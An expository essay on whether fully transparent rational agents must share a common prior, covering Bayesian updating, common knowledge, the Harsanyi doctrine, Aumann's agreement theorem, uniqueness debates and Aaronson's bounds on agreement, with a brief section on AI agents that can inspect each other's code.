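# Must Fully Transparent Rational Agents Share a Common Prior?

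## Priors, information and what transparency would reveal

A common prior is a single assignment of probabilities that yields each agent's beliefs when updated on what that agent has learned. Economists and game theorists routinely assume that rational agents have one. On this assumption, two rational people who put different odds on rain tomorrow must have different information, such as different forecasts. Critics have long doubted the assumption. Their doubt is clearest in the extreme case where two rational agents disclose everything to each other, meaning their evidence, their starting probabilities, and how they came to have those probabilities. If their beliefs still differ, hidden information can't explain the difference.

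### Prior and posterior

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before receiving the evidence under discussion. Its posterior is the set it assigns after taking that evidence into account. Moving from prior to posterior is called updating, which on the Bayesian view follows a fixed rule: the agent gives zero probability to every possibility the evidence excludes and scales up the remaining probabilities proportionally until they add up to one.

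Suppose an engineer, Ann, thinks a valve is as likely to leak as not. She runs a test that always gives a warning when a valve leaks, but also gives one for half of all sound valves. The test gives a warning. Out of 100 valves like this one, Ann would expect 50 to leak, all with warnings, and 50 to be sound, 25 of them with warnings. So 50 of the 75 warnings come from leaking valves, and her probability of a leak rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

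Her colleague Bob watches the same test, but his prior for a leak is 1/5. He expects 20 valves in 100 to leak and 80 to be sound. The test flags all 20 leaking valves and gives false warnings for 40 of the sound ones, so 20 of the 60 warnings are genuine and his posterior is 1/3. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, and they agree completely about how reliable the test is. The warning made both of them think a leak more likely, but her posterior is above one half and his is below it.

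A probability is a prior only relative to some particular evidence, though. Bob's 1/5 is a prior with respect to today's test, but it may itself be the posterior from twenty years of looking at valves. Much of the argument about common priors depends on how far back one can trace beliefs in this way, and on whether anything remains once all the experience is taken out.

### States, partitions and common knowledge

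Theorists model what each agent knows by listing the possible states of the world and recording which of them the agent can tell apart. The game theorist Robert Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) lays out the standard set-up, in which every agent has a prior over the states and an information partition. The partition divides the states into cells, which are groups of states the agent cannot tell apart. The agent knows only which cell the true state is in.

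A tank holds one, two, three or four metres of water, and is full at four. The four levels can be drawn as dots in a row, with loops grouping the levels that an agent cannot tell apart. Ann's gauge shows only whether the water level is in the lower or upper half of the tank, so one of her loops contains dots one and two and the other contains three and four. Bob has one light that comes on only at one metre and another that comes on only at four, so his loops contain one alone, two and three together, and four alone. The tank actually holds one metre.

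Ann and Bob both know that the tank is not full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls this mutual knowledge. Common knowledge requires much more. Everyone must know the fact, everyone must know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Here that condition fails after a few steps. Ann cannot rule out that the level is two metres. If it were two metres, Bob could not rule out three. If it were three, Ann's gauge would show the upper half, and she could not rule out a full tank. Ann therefore does not know that Bob knows that she knows the tank is not full.

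A fact is common knowledge only if it holds at every dot that can be reached from the true state by moving from dot to dot, staying inside someone's loop at each step. The fact that the tank is not full fails this test, because the steps lead to dot four, where it is full. If someone says aloud in front of both people that the tank is not full, dot four is ruled out and the fact becomes common knowledge, even though both already knew it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a class in which every student privately knows that the instructor will be late, and this becomes common knowledge when one of them says so openly.

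Disclosure between transparent agents must be open in this way. If Ann reads Bob's notes while he is out of the room, she learns a lot, but Bob does not know that she has read them, so his beliefs about her beliefs do not change.

### One prior for everybody

If Ann and Bob both start by giving each depth, shown as a dot, a probability of 1/4, they have a common prior. They still disagree after reading their instruments, with Ann giving one metre a probability of 1/2 and Bob certain of it. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997) describes a similar case, in which two scientists both give a proposition a 75 percent chance and then run different experiments. One updates to 12/14, about 86 percent, and the other to 15/21, about 71 percent. A common prior is compatible with any amount of disagreement, as long as differences in information account for all of it.

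Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, gives an exact definition. Agents have a common prior if there is one probability distribution p over the states that meets two conditions. It gives every cell C of every agent's partition a probability above zero, and each agent's belief in any event E, once the agent finds itself in cell C, equals

p(E and C) / p(C).

The first condition matters because a distribution that gave zero probability to Bob's light coming on would not determine what Bob should believe when it did. His beliefs would be consistent with that distribution but would not follow from it.

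The Harsanyi doctrine, also called the common prior assumption, is the view that the probabilities of rational agents differ only because their information differs. It goes back to *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, three papers from 1967–68 in which the economist John Harsanyi was trying to solve a different problem. The first paper (Harsanyi, 1967) considers two competing firms that do not know each other's costs. The price the first firm charges depends on what it thinks the second firm's costs are, on what it thinks the second firm thinks about the first firm's costs, and so on without end.

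Harsanyi avoided this problem by imagining a lottery that draws each firm from a population of possible firms, which differ in their costs, their finances and what they know about their rivals. Both firms know the odds of this lottery, which Harsanyi called the basic probability distribution, but each sees only its own draw. A firm's beliefs about its rival are then the lottery's odds given the firm's own draw, so one distribution replaces the whole hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs.

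Harsanyi called beliefs consistent when such a lottery could have produced them, and he recognized that beliefs might be inconsistent. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, he recommended a consistent model "in the absence of special reasons to the contrary" and then extended the theory to the inconsistent case. This advice to modelers is considerably weaker than what is now called the Harsanyi doctrine.

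The lottery is also a fiction, since no actual firm went through a stage of not knowing which firm it would be. Some economists concluded that a common prior had no clear meaning where there was no earlier stage at which everyone had the same information. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) answers this worry by treating a common prior as a property of agents' current beliefs, which can be viewed as if they came from a single prior, whether or not they did. The paper starts with the special case that matters here, in which every agent's beliefs are common knowledge and having a common prior amounts to having identical beliefs. So for agents who have disclosed all their beliefs, asking whether they share a common prior is the same as asking whether they agree.

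### Evidence, priors and origins

An agent could be transparent only about its evidence. If Ann and Bob pool their readings of the tank, each is left with the overlap of their two loops, which is dot one. If the tank had held two metres, neither could have determined the exact depth alone, but together they could have. Agents who pool all their evidence always end up in the same cell, and if they also have a common prior, they end up with the same posterior. In the valve example, by contrast, Ann and Bob have no evidence left to pool about the test, yet their probabilities remain at 2/3 and 1/3.

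Ann and Bob could then disclose their priors, which cannot be inferred from their posteriors alone. Ann's even split between one and two metres fits a prior of 1/4 on every depth, but it also fits a prior of 1/10 on each of the lower two depths and 4/10 on each of the upper two. Lipman makes the general point that any prior with the right conditional probabilities fits the same posteriors. Once Ann and Bob have told each other that they began at 1/2 and 1/5, they can fully explain their difference over the valve, but they do not yet have a reason to remove it.

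Last, transparency would reveal how the agent came to have its prior. If Bob got his 1/5 from a maintenance log in which one valve in five leaked, the number was based on evidence, and Ann will want to see the log. If 1/5 was a default that somebody typed into a form, Ann learns nothing about valves, but Bob learns that his prior was arbitrary. It is much harder to say what he should do about that. Davis and Dixon-Luinenburg write in *Common Priors* that it would be "awfully strange" for a rational agent's beliefs to depend on accidents of how it started out, and many people who accept the doctrine do so for a similar reason.

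Disclosing priors adds nothing in the standard models, because they already assume that the agents know one another's priors. Aumann's explanation is that a state is supposed to describe everything anyone might be uncertain about. Suppose Bob suspects that Ann's gauge is broken, and so does not know her partition. Then the four dots were not complete descriptions, and the modeller needs eight, one for each depth with a working gauge and one for each depth with a broken gauge. Similarly, if Bob is unsure which prior Ann has, the modeller must split the states again until they include that uncertainty and everyone knows the agents' priors over the larger set. Partitions and priors are therefore common knowledge in any such model, although Aumann adds that "know" has only its everyday sense here, since a prior is not itself an event in the model. He says explicitly that this does not make the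 priors equal, which requires a further assumption. Nor do agents use their knowledge of the others' priors, because each one reaches its decision with its own prior and its own partition.

Lipman gives about the smallest possible example of disagreement between transparent agents. An asset is worth either 1 or 2. Its owner gives the lower value a probability of 2/3, a possible buyer gives it 1/3, and neither has any private information. The owner therefore expects a value of 4/3 and the buyer 5/3, and all of this is common knowledge. They disagree even though they have no evidence to exchange and no priors to reveal. The example contains no contradiction, so the logic of updating alone does not force transparent agents to agree. A defender of the doctrine will deny that both agents are *rational*, which the example does not settle.

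Lipman shows the importance of common knowledge with a second model of the example, in which the owner and buyer have a common prior. He makes many equally likely copies of the two states, and gives the owner cells with two low-value copies and one high-value copy, and the buyer cells with one low and two high. The owner again assigns probability 2/3 to the low value and the buyer 1/3, but now only because their information differs. With enough copies, the two models match in what each party believes, in what each believes about the other's beliefs, and so on up to any finite number of levels, but never at all levels. Lipman proves that such a common-prior model exists for any finite model in which the agents agree about which states have probability zero. Two agents who compare beliefs through a finite number of levels therefore cannot tell from those beliefs alone whether their priors differ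 or only their information does.

In the standard models, the modeller writes the priors down at the start, and nothing records where they came from. If transparency adds anything that these models do not already assume, the origin of the priors is the most likely place to find it.

### Agents that can read each other

Full disclosure between people is a thought experiment, because nobody can convey a lifetime of experience. Software can come closer. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) counts programs as mutually transparent when each can inspect the others' internal workings, whether code or the weights of a trained model. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents wrote their strategies as Python programs, and each program received its opponent's source code before play began.

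Someone can read a program's code without learning its prior. A short program may contain an explicit probability, but nothing in a language model's weights is labelled "prior", and the probabilities the weights encode may be hard to extract. An AI agent could also share its memory and the record of its training, which would bring it closer to disclosing its evidence and the origin of its prior. Full transparency remains an idealisation, but AI agents might come much closer to it than people do.

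They might have a strong reason to try. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. Companies can trade, which means paying to bargain and enforce contracts, or merge, which means paying to keep managers and staff in line. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, since it would mean something like creating a third AI to replace them both. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai described such a merger as combining the two agents' utility functions, which represent numerically what each agent wants. But an agent also needs probabilities. If one of the original agents gives the leak a probability of 2/3 and the other gives it 1/3, somebody has to choose a probability for the successor, or find a way for it to act without a single one.

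Three questions about such a pair are easily confused. The first is whether the agents will agree, which is a prediction and depends on how they work. Two programs that both adopt the average of their disclosed probabilities will always agree, whether or not that is wise. The second is whether they ought to agree, that is, whether an agent that keeps its own prior after full disclosure has made a mistake. Predicting what agents will do does not settle this. The third is whether they need to agree in order to merge. This depends on what an agreement to act together requires, and the answer could be no even if disagreement is always a mistake, just as two farmers with different views about the weather can still sign a contract about the harvest.

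## Two people given the same information

Ann and Bob know only that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. A visitor asks how likely the next cube is to have sides shorter than half a metre. Ann spreads her probability evenly over the possible lengths, and since half of them are below half a metre, she answers 1/2. Bob spreads his evenly over the possible volumes, which run from 0 to 1 cubic metre. A cube with half-metre sides has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic metre, so he answers 1/8. Someone who spread probability evenly over the possible areas of a face would answer 1/4.

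The philosopher Bas van Fraassen described a factory like this in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) to criticise the principle of indifference, the rule that a person with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give them equal probabilities. Ann and Bob both followed the rule but got different answers, because the rule does not specify what the possibilities are. Neither of them is neutral about everything. Ann expects an average side of 1/2 metre and an average volume of 1/4 cubic metre, while Bob expects 3/4 metre and 1/2 cubic metre.

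Ann and Bob are transparent in every sense here. They have the same evidence, they have told each other their priors, and they know that Ann's prior comes from buying timber by the metre and Bob's from buying concrete by the cubic metre. Ann still answers 1/2 and Bob 1/8. If the Harsanyi doctrine is right, at least one of them is irrational.

### Rules for choosing a prior

One way to find out who is wrong would be to find a rule that picks out the right prior. The physicist Edwin Jaynes championed two candidates. One is to choose, among the distributions that fit what one knows, the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. If one knows nothing about a die, this rule gives each face a probability of 1/6. If one learns that the long-run average roll is 4.5 instead of 3.5, it gives about 0.35 to a six and 0.05 to a one. The rule works well for dice because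 the six faces are a natural list of possibilities. For the cubes, the most spread-out distribution over length is Ann's and the most spread-out over volume is Bob's, so one has to choose between length and volume before applying the rule.

Jaynes's other idea was to use symmetry. If Ann and Bob know nothing about the scale of the cubes, their answers shouldn't change when they switch from metres to feet. This leads to a prior that gives equal probability to equal ratios, so a side between 1 and 10 centimetres is as likely as one between 10 and 100. Doubling a cube's side always multiplies its volume by eight, so equal ratios of length correspond to equal ratios of volume, and Ann and Bob get the same answer whether they start from length or volume. If the smallest possible cube has a side of 1 centimetre, they both get a probability of about 0.85 that the side is under half a metre.

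But nobody told them what the smallest cube was. If it is 1 millimetre, the answer becomes 0.90. If there is no smallest cube, the rule fails, because there are infinitely many tenfold ranges below one metre and they can't all have the same positive probability and add up to one. People who know that the largest cube is one metre also probably know something about scale.

Harsanyi thought that rules of this sort could work. Hédoin (2016) reports in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that Harsanyi believed a Bayesian could accept a single correct set of probabilities for each situation, and that he suggested simplicity and indifference among the criteria for finding it. This is much bolder than his advice to modellers in the 1960s. Hédoin objects that such criteria cannot work by themselves when the uncertainty is about other people. If Ann wants to predict what Bob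 will do, her prediction depends on Bob's prior. She can therefore use the criteria safely only if she believes that Bob uses them too, which she cannot learn from the criteria themselves. This difficulty is serious for strangers but less so for transparent agents, because Ann can see which criteria Bob uses.

A defender of the doctrine doesn't need a formula, just as one can be confident that a long sum has only one right answer before working it out. But without a formula, the defender needs some other reason to think there is only one right answer about the cubes.

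### Tastes and probabilities

Economists routinely allow people to have different tastes but hardly ever different priors. Aumann's explanation was that tastes are personal in a way that probabilities are not. People try to make unbiased estimates and criticise one another for wishful thinking, but an unbiased taste for chocolate makes no sense. It would also be silly to ask an expert what one's tastes should be, though one can ask how likely something is. Aumann concluded that there is no rational basis for different probabilities among people who have "always been fed precisely the same information".

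These observations do show that a prior can be bad. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, imagines someone who gives a 50 percent chance to Bigfoot standing in the next room. Few people would treat this as a matter of taste, like a preference for vanilla ice cream. But ruling out the Bigfoot prior is much weaker than ruling out all priors except one. Neither Ann nor Bob is engaged in wishful thinking, and an expert on cube factories could help them only by giving them new information.

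Aumann also argued, on practical grounds, that theories predict much less if modellers allow different priors. He gave a game in which whatever one player wins the other loses, and each has one clearly best strategy. If both play it, the first wins 1 and the second loses 1. With different priors, the players can settle on other strategies from which each expects to win 3, although their winnings must add up to zero. Aumann thought that such results hide the conflict of interest that game theory is supposed to study.

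That is a reason for economists to prefer common priors in their models, but it has no bearing on whether Bob has made a mistake. Even as advice to economists, it may be too strong. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows earlier work in arguing that dropping the assumption does not make every outcome possible. For example, Morris (1995) reached a definite result in *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning*. He modelled traders who do not know how an asset's dividends are distributed and who start from priors reasonable for people in that position. While they learn, they pay more for the asset because each hopes to resell it to another. Morris used this to explain a puzzle about the pricing of newly listed shares.

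### Genes as information

In his published defence, Aumann says that differences in "information and experience" should explain differences in probability. In a 1985 draft, he had gone further and treated a person's genes as information. Gilboa (1992) records that argument in *Why the Empty Shells Were Not Fired*, a short note on why Aumann took it out.

The argument for a common prior starts with two adults, who may have different beliefs because they have had different experiences. Without those experiences, they would have only the beliefs they were born with, which may also differ because genes affect how people think. So the argument removes the genes too, leaving two reasoning beings that do not yet know which people they will become. Aumann called them empty shells. Nothing distinguishes one shell from the other, so they must have the same prior. Each then learns which genes it has,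 updates its beliefs, and becomes a person.

If upbringing and genes both count as information, it is hard to see what could refute the doctrine. Ann and Bob would then have different information about the cubes, because she learned to think in lengths and he learned to think in volumes. Any two people who disagree will differ in some such way, so the broad version of the doctrine is nearly true by definition for people who keep things to themselves.

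It isn't trivial for transparent agents, though, because they can share information. If Bob's upbringing is evidence about the cubes, Ann can update on it once he tells her about it, and he can do the same with her upbringing. With a common prior, they should then agree. But they have told each other everything and still disagree, so calling their upbringings information no longer explains the difference. The defender has to say that Ann and Bob ought to treat their upbringings as information and have failed to do so.

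This would require a view about how upbringing is connected with the size of cubes. A gene for thinking in volumes would be evidence of large cubes only if it were more common in worlds where cubes are large. Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) makes a similar point about evolution. People can trust the priors in their genes to the extent that evolution worked like Bayesian updating, so that the genes carry information about the world. But that process also needs a starting prior, which would have to be the prior of someone who knew nothing.

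Gilboa raises further doubts about the shells. The argument assumes that only a difference in priors needs explaining, but one could equally ask why two shells should have the same prior and find no reason. It is also unclear what it means for a shell to have a prior, because the usual theory infers probabilities from preferences, and a shell may not have any.

Aumann dropped the argument after finding a flaw in it himself. Suppose two shells contain the same sentences, including "I am more likely to become player 1 than the other shell is." "I" refers to a different shell in each, so they disagree about who will become player 1. One could try to remove the word "I" from what the shells know, but Gilboa replies that they could then never find out who they were. If both hear a broadcast that the shell by the window is David, neither can use this unless it already knows whether it is the one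 by the window. He concludes that rational beings can't start out in completely identical positions and later learn their identities.

The flaw concerns beliefs about oneself, so it doesn't rule out the claim that the shells would agree about the size of the next cube. But that claim would again rest on the principle of indifference, this time applied to shells.

### Personal probabilities and the missing prior stage

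The main alternative to the doctrine comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. His *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) sets out axioms for consistent choice and shows that anyone who obeys them acts as if maximising expected utility according to some set of probabilities. As Morris (1997) puts it, readers of this theory "are not encouraged to ask where the probabilities come from". Ann and Bob can both satisfy the axioms while assigning different probabilities to the same event.

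Savage was less of a subjectivist than this suggests. Aumann points out that Savage tried to remove personal elements from his probabilities and said he would welcome any further criteria of reasonable judgment. Savage also liked to say that all reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions after enough observations. Suppose Ann and Bob received three independent clues about the next cube, each ten times as likely if the cube is small as if it is large. Ann's probability that it is small would rise from 1/2 to 99.9 percent, and Bob's from 1/8 to 99.3 percent. Those probabilities are close enough for most purposes, but Ann and Bob have no such clues, and the question is what they should believe now.

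Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked Aumann's question about tastes and probabilities in almost the same words, but did not find the usual answers persuasive. Hédoin reports Morris's view that most defences of common priors are pragmatic. Hédoin adds that if economists worry about being able to explain anything by choosing convenient priors, they should have the same worry about tastes, since choosing convenient tastes can also explain almost any behaviour.

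Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, was among the economists who doubted that a common prior means anything without an earlier stage. He distinguishes two readings of a model with priors. On the first, the agents really held these beliefs at an earlier time and have learned things since. The prior then means something, but there is no reason everyone's should have been the same. On the second, there was no such time. The agents have their present beliefs about the world and about one another's beliefs, and the priors are only the theorist's convenient way of writing these down.

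Aumann replied in the same year, and Hédoin sets out the reply. Aumann starts from two axioms, that people with the same information have the same probabilities and that people update by Bayes' rule. He proves that people who satisfy both share a common prior. It doesn't matter to him that the prior stage may be imaginary, because axiomatic arguments often "depend crucially on hypothetical, artificial situations that never existed". If there was a real earlier stage at which people had different priors, he would say that they already had different information, and would imagine a stage before that one. He saw no evidence or argument that people could have different priors and all know it.

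Hédoin calls this defence tautological because its first axiom is more or less the doctrine itself. He offers sports betting as an everyday example of people who disagree on the same information. The charge seems right if the defence is meant to justify the doctrine, since nobody who thinks that Ann and Bob are both rational will accept the axiom. But Aumann does explain what the doctrine could mean without a real prior stage, which was part of what Gul had asked for.

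Bonanno and Nehring do this better, by looking only at present beliefs. They discuss an example of Gul's in which Ann knows whether it is raining, while Bob gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. Ann doesn't know which, and thinks the two equally likely. All of this is common knowledge. No single prior fits these beliefs, although there is no event about which the two openly disagree. To bring out the conflict, imagine a ticket with these payments:

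| | Bob's probability of rain is 0.4 | Bob's probability of rain is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 22 |
| Dry | 20 | 2 |

Ann expects the ticket to pay 11 whether or not it is raining, because she takes the average along a row. Bob expects 12 in either case. Both know this, so they openly disagree about the ticket's value. Bonanno and Nehring show that two people have no open disagreement of this kind if and only if they have a common prior in a weak sense. The doctrine is therefore meaningful even for agents who never went through a prior stage.

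### Uniqueness and permissivism

Philosophers debate this question under the name "uniqueness". Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014), takes the thesis from the philosopher Roger White. According to this thesis, if one attitude to a claim is fully rational on some total evidence, anyone with that evidence who has a different attitude is less than fully rational. The Bayesian version requires everyone to have the same prior. Permissivists, who deny uniqueness, think the same evidence can allow more than one rational opinion.

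White's best-known argument, in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), is that permissivism would make belief arbitrary. Suppose the evidence in a trial allows a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. The juror could save time by taking a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. Either belief would be rational, so it is hard to say what the juror would gain by thinking about the evidence instead. Most people find this absurd, and White takes that as a reason to reject permissivism.

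Miriam Schoenfield, in *Permission to Believe* (2014), replies that people have standards for weighing evidence and think their own standards tend to lead to the truth, which they don't think about a random pill. It therefore makes sense to a juror to reason from her own standards, even if someone with different standards could rationally reach the opposite verdict. This is a plausible account of jurors and scientists, who have some experience of how well their ways of thinking work. It is less plausible for Ann, who has no reason to think that starting from lengths is a good way to find out about cube factories. Once she notices this, her answer of 1/2 does look rather like a belief caused by a pill.

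Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec give another answer to White in *When Rational Reasoners Disagree* (2019). In their example, ten people in a room have the same evidence but reason about it in different ways. On every question, nine reach one conclusion and the tenth reaches the opposite. The nine are always right, and nobody can predict who the tenth will be. Each person is therefore right 90 percent of the time and has good reason to prefer reasoning to a random pill, even though the others reason differently.

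Suppose that two people in the room compare conclusions and find that they differ. One of them must be the odd one out, and it is equally likely to be either, so both should lower their confidence from 90 percent to 50. Their evidence allowed different opinions only until they talked, so a permissivist can accept that transparent agents often ought to agree. But this depends on the track record. Ann and Bob have no record of guessing the sizes of cubes, so learning Bob's answer doesn't tell Ann how far to move.

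The single rational response to the factory could also be a set of probability distributions rather than one number, as in a version of uniqueness that Lederman describes. Everyone who knew only what Ann and Bob know might then have to hold a range that includes both 1/8 and 1/2. Ann and Bob would both be wrong, because each is more definite than the evidence allows. This seems the most natural way to apply uniqueness to the cubes. But people who disagree about the right prior can also disagree about which distributions belong in the set.

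### Priors as a kind of preference

All these arguments treat a prior as a belief, which might be right or wrong. Dai considers the possibility that it is something else. He lists four things that the probabilities of possible worlds might be:

- beliefs about which world is the real one
- beliefs about which world one is in, if all of them are real
- degrees to which the worlds are real
- measures of how much one cares about each world

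Dai finds something arbitrary in all of them. A prior should represent complete ignorance, yet any particular prior favours some worlds over others, and nothing explains why it favours those. He leans towards the last view because arbitrariness is less of a problem there than in the others, as people don't usually have to justify what they care about.

The mathematics of choice makes this view hard to refute. An agent evaluates an action by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its utility and adding up the results. Bob gives probability 1/8 to a small cube and 7/8 to a large one. He will make exactly the same choices as someone who gives each 1/2, as Ann does, but multiplies all of Bob's utilities by seven when the cube is large. No one could tell from Bob's choices which description of him is right.

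Hanson (2018), in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. Saying that a flood is unlikely means something different from saying that one doesn't much care what happens if it floods, so the first claim can't be converted into the second whenever it is convenient. His separate argument for common priors concerns where priors come from.

Matolcsi doubts that we could tell the two apart by looking beyond choices, for instance at what Bob anticipates or what surprises him. On his account, anticipating an event is betting some of your time on thinking about it, and surprise is how it feels to lose that bet. A person who cared seven times as much about worlds with large cubes would spend more time preparing for large cubes, and might well feel just as Bob does.

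A commenter on Dai's post raised a more practical worry, asking why, if priors are only a matter of what one cares about, one should not care only about worlds in which everything turns out well. Dai answered that people do not choose what they care about in this way, just as they do not decide to be infinitely pleased with everything. He asked whether the commenter would put all his money into lottery tickets if given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai said, he already cares more about the simple worlds in which lottery tickets usually lose. The commenter conceded that this was a good point.

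The view is more convincing for whole worlds than for cubes. It is strange to say that Bob cares more about what happens when cubes are large, because he would say that he is indifferent to their size and was only trying to guess it. On Dai's view, though, his guess still ultimately depends on how he weighs the worlds that fit his evidence. If that weighting is a preference, he could explain it fully to Ann without giving her any reason to share it. They could still bargain over what to do, as people with different tastes often do.

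## Two coin tossers who tell each other their probabilities

Ann and Bob find a bent coin and want to know how likely it is to land heads. This time they have a common uniform prior, which treats every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each tosses the coin once without the other seeing. Ann gets heads and Bob gets tails.

With a uniform prior, the probability of heads on the next toss is

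(heads seen + 1) / (tosses seen + 2).

Ann's probability is therefore 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Neither describes their toss, but when Ann says "2/3", Bob can work out that she saw heads, and from his "1/3" she can work out that he saw tails. Both now know about one head and one tail, so both move to 1/2.

Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) contains this example and a harder version. In the harder version, Ann tosses three heads and one tail, Bob tosses one head and three tails, and neither knows how many tosses the other had. Their probabilities are again 2/3 and 1/3, but Bob can no longer tell whether Ann's probability comes from one toss or four.

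Aumann did not work out this version, but one more assumption makes it easy. Suppose both know that each was equally likely to get one toss or four. Given what Ann has seen, she thinks there is a 21/29 chance that Bob's 1/3 came from a single tail rather than one head in four tosses, so she lowers her probability of heads only to 16/29, or about 0.55. Bob raises his to 13/29, or about 0.45. They announce these numbers too. If Ann had tossed only once, she would now have said 47/98, so Bob can tell that she tossed four times, and she learns the same about him. Both now know that their tosses total four heads and four tails, and they agree on 1/2.

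### The theorem and its proof

Aumann proved that two people with a common prior cannot, in his phrase, "agree to disagree", meaning that if their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

The proof takes a few lines. Call the event A, the common prior p, Ann's posterior a and Bob's posterior b. Let S be the set of all states that one can reach from the true state by moving from dot to dot inside someone's loop, as with the water tank. Since Ann's posterior is common knowledge, it equals a everywhere in S. The set S consists of whole cells of Ann's partition, and in each such cell C

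p(A and C) = a × p(C).

Adding up over all her cells in S gives p(A and S) = a × p(S). Because S also consists of whole cells of Bob's partition, the same sum for him gives p(A and S) = b × p(S). Since p(S) is above zero, a = b.

*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) explains the idea by imagining an Ann who knows only that the true state is somewhere in S. She would know that she had some good reason to answer a, but not which one, so she would answer a. A Bob who knew only that the state was in S would answer b. This imagined Ann and Bob have the same information and the same prior, so they must give the same answer.

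Aumann called his result mathematically trivial, but the economists John Geanakoplos and Heracles Polemarchakis recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that when they were students, neither they nor their adviser Kenneth Arrow could believe it.

Ann and Bob can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states, which can be depths of one, two, three and four metres in the tank. Ann has the same gauge as before, but Bob has only the light that comes on when the tank is full. Suppose the water is one metre deep, and each of them gives a probability that the depth is at an extreme, either one metre or four. Ann cannot tell one metre from two, so she says 1/2. Bob can rule out only four metres, so he says 1/3. Ann knows Bob's number because his light is off at both of the depths she considers possible. Bob knows Ann's because her gauge always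 leaves her with one extreme depth and one middle depth, so she says 1/2 whatever the depth.

But Bob cannot rule out three metres. At that depth, Ann would think that the tank might be full and that Bob might be certain of it. So Bob does not know whether Ann knows his probability. If he says "1/3", Ann learns nothing about the water, but Bob can learn something from her reply. His statement openly rules out a full tank, so if Ann's gauge showed the upper half, she would be sure of three metres and would answer 0. When she says 1/2 instead, Bob rules out three metres and moves to 1/2 as well.

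### How long the conversation takes

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that such a conversation always ends in agreement if there are finitely many states. Each announcement rules out the states in which the speaker would have given a different probability, and eventually there are no more states to rule out this way. Each person can then predict what the other will say, their probabilities are common knowledge, and Aumann's theorem applies.

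The two scientists in Bonanno and Nehring's example, whose estimates after their experiments were 12/14 and 15/21, need two exchanges to agree. The first exchange moves them to 7/9 and 15/17, and after the second they both settle on 7/9. That is about 78 percent, up from the 75 percent they held before the experiments. The proposition is false, so the evidence and the exchanges together led them to agree on an estimate further from the truth.

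Two people may also move closer to agreement without their announcements showing it. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could construct a case in which two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and then agree. In *Rational Dialogues* they proved that any finite series of announcements could be the start of a rational conversation, as long as nobody disputes a claim of complete certainty. For instance, two people might each say 1/4 twice and then both jump to 3/4. A transcript of a long disagreement is therefore not enough to conclude that the two people had different priors.

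People can also agree without using all their evidence. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, then tell each other how probable they think it is that the coins match. Each says 1/2 whatever they have seen, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although showing each other the coins would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare. If both coins had even a slight known bias towards heads, Bob could work out Ann's toss from the probability she gave. Transparent agents avoid the problem anyway, since they show each other the coins.

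A conversation that must end could still last too long to be of any use. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspected that this was why honest people go on disagreeing, but Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) proves otherwise. Ann and Bob take turns announcing their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1. They will be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

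1 / (δε²)

messages. To come within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4, they need at most 64. The number of possible states makes no difference, so the limit is the same for the water tank and for the world's climate.

The proof tracks the average square of an agent's estimate over all states, weighted by the common prior. This average tends to be larger for better-informed agents, because their estimates are more spread out, but it can never exceed 1. After Ann announces her estimate and Bob updates on it, the average square of his new estimate exceeds that of hers by exactly the average squared gap between the two. So as long as there is a chance of at least δ that the two estimates are more than ε apart, each message adds more than δε², which can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. Aaronson also showed that instead of exact numbers, the agents can say only whether their estimates are "high",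 "medium" or "low" compared with what an eavesdropper would estimate from the conversation alone. They then need more messages, but only by a constant factor.

Aaronson proved only that both agents *expect* to agree quickly, because the probability of success is calculated from their shared prior. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, they may not actually do so. The updating can also be very hard to compute. Aaronson gave a method for agents with limited computing power, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is already about 262,000 when δ and ε are both 1/4. He admitted that this was impractical, but still concluded that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement and that attention should return to where differences in priors come from. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends his approach to agents who reveal only which action they would choose.

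### How people actually talk

Conversations between perfect Bayesians would sound strange. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 percent, and Ann replies that she thinks it is 90 percent. If they have a common prior, she should expect his next number to be 90 percent on average. It may be higher or lower, but she can't predict which. In an ordinary conversation, one might expect her to hope only that Bob will come up to 10 or 15 percent out of politeness.

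Real people can usually predict whether the other person's next guess will be above or below their own. Cowen and Hanson imagine two witnesses guessing the age of a car. John says six years and Mary says three, and Mary can be fairly confident that John's next guess will still be above three. If she is repeatedly right about this, John is not making full use of the information in her guesses.

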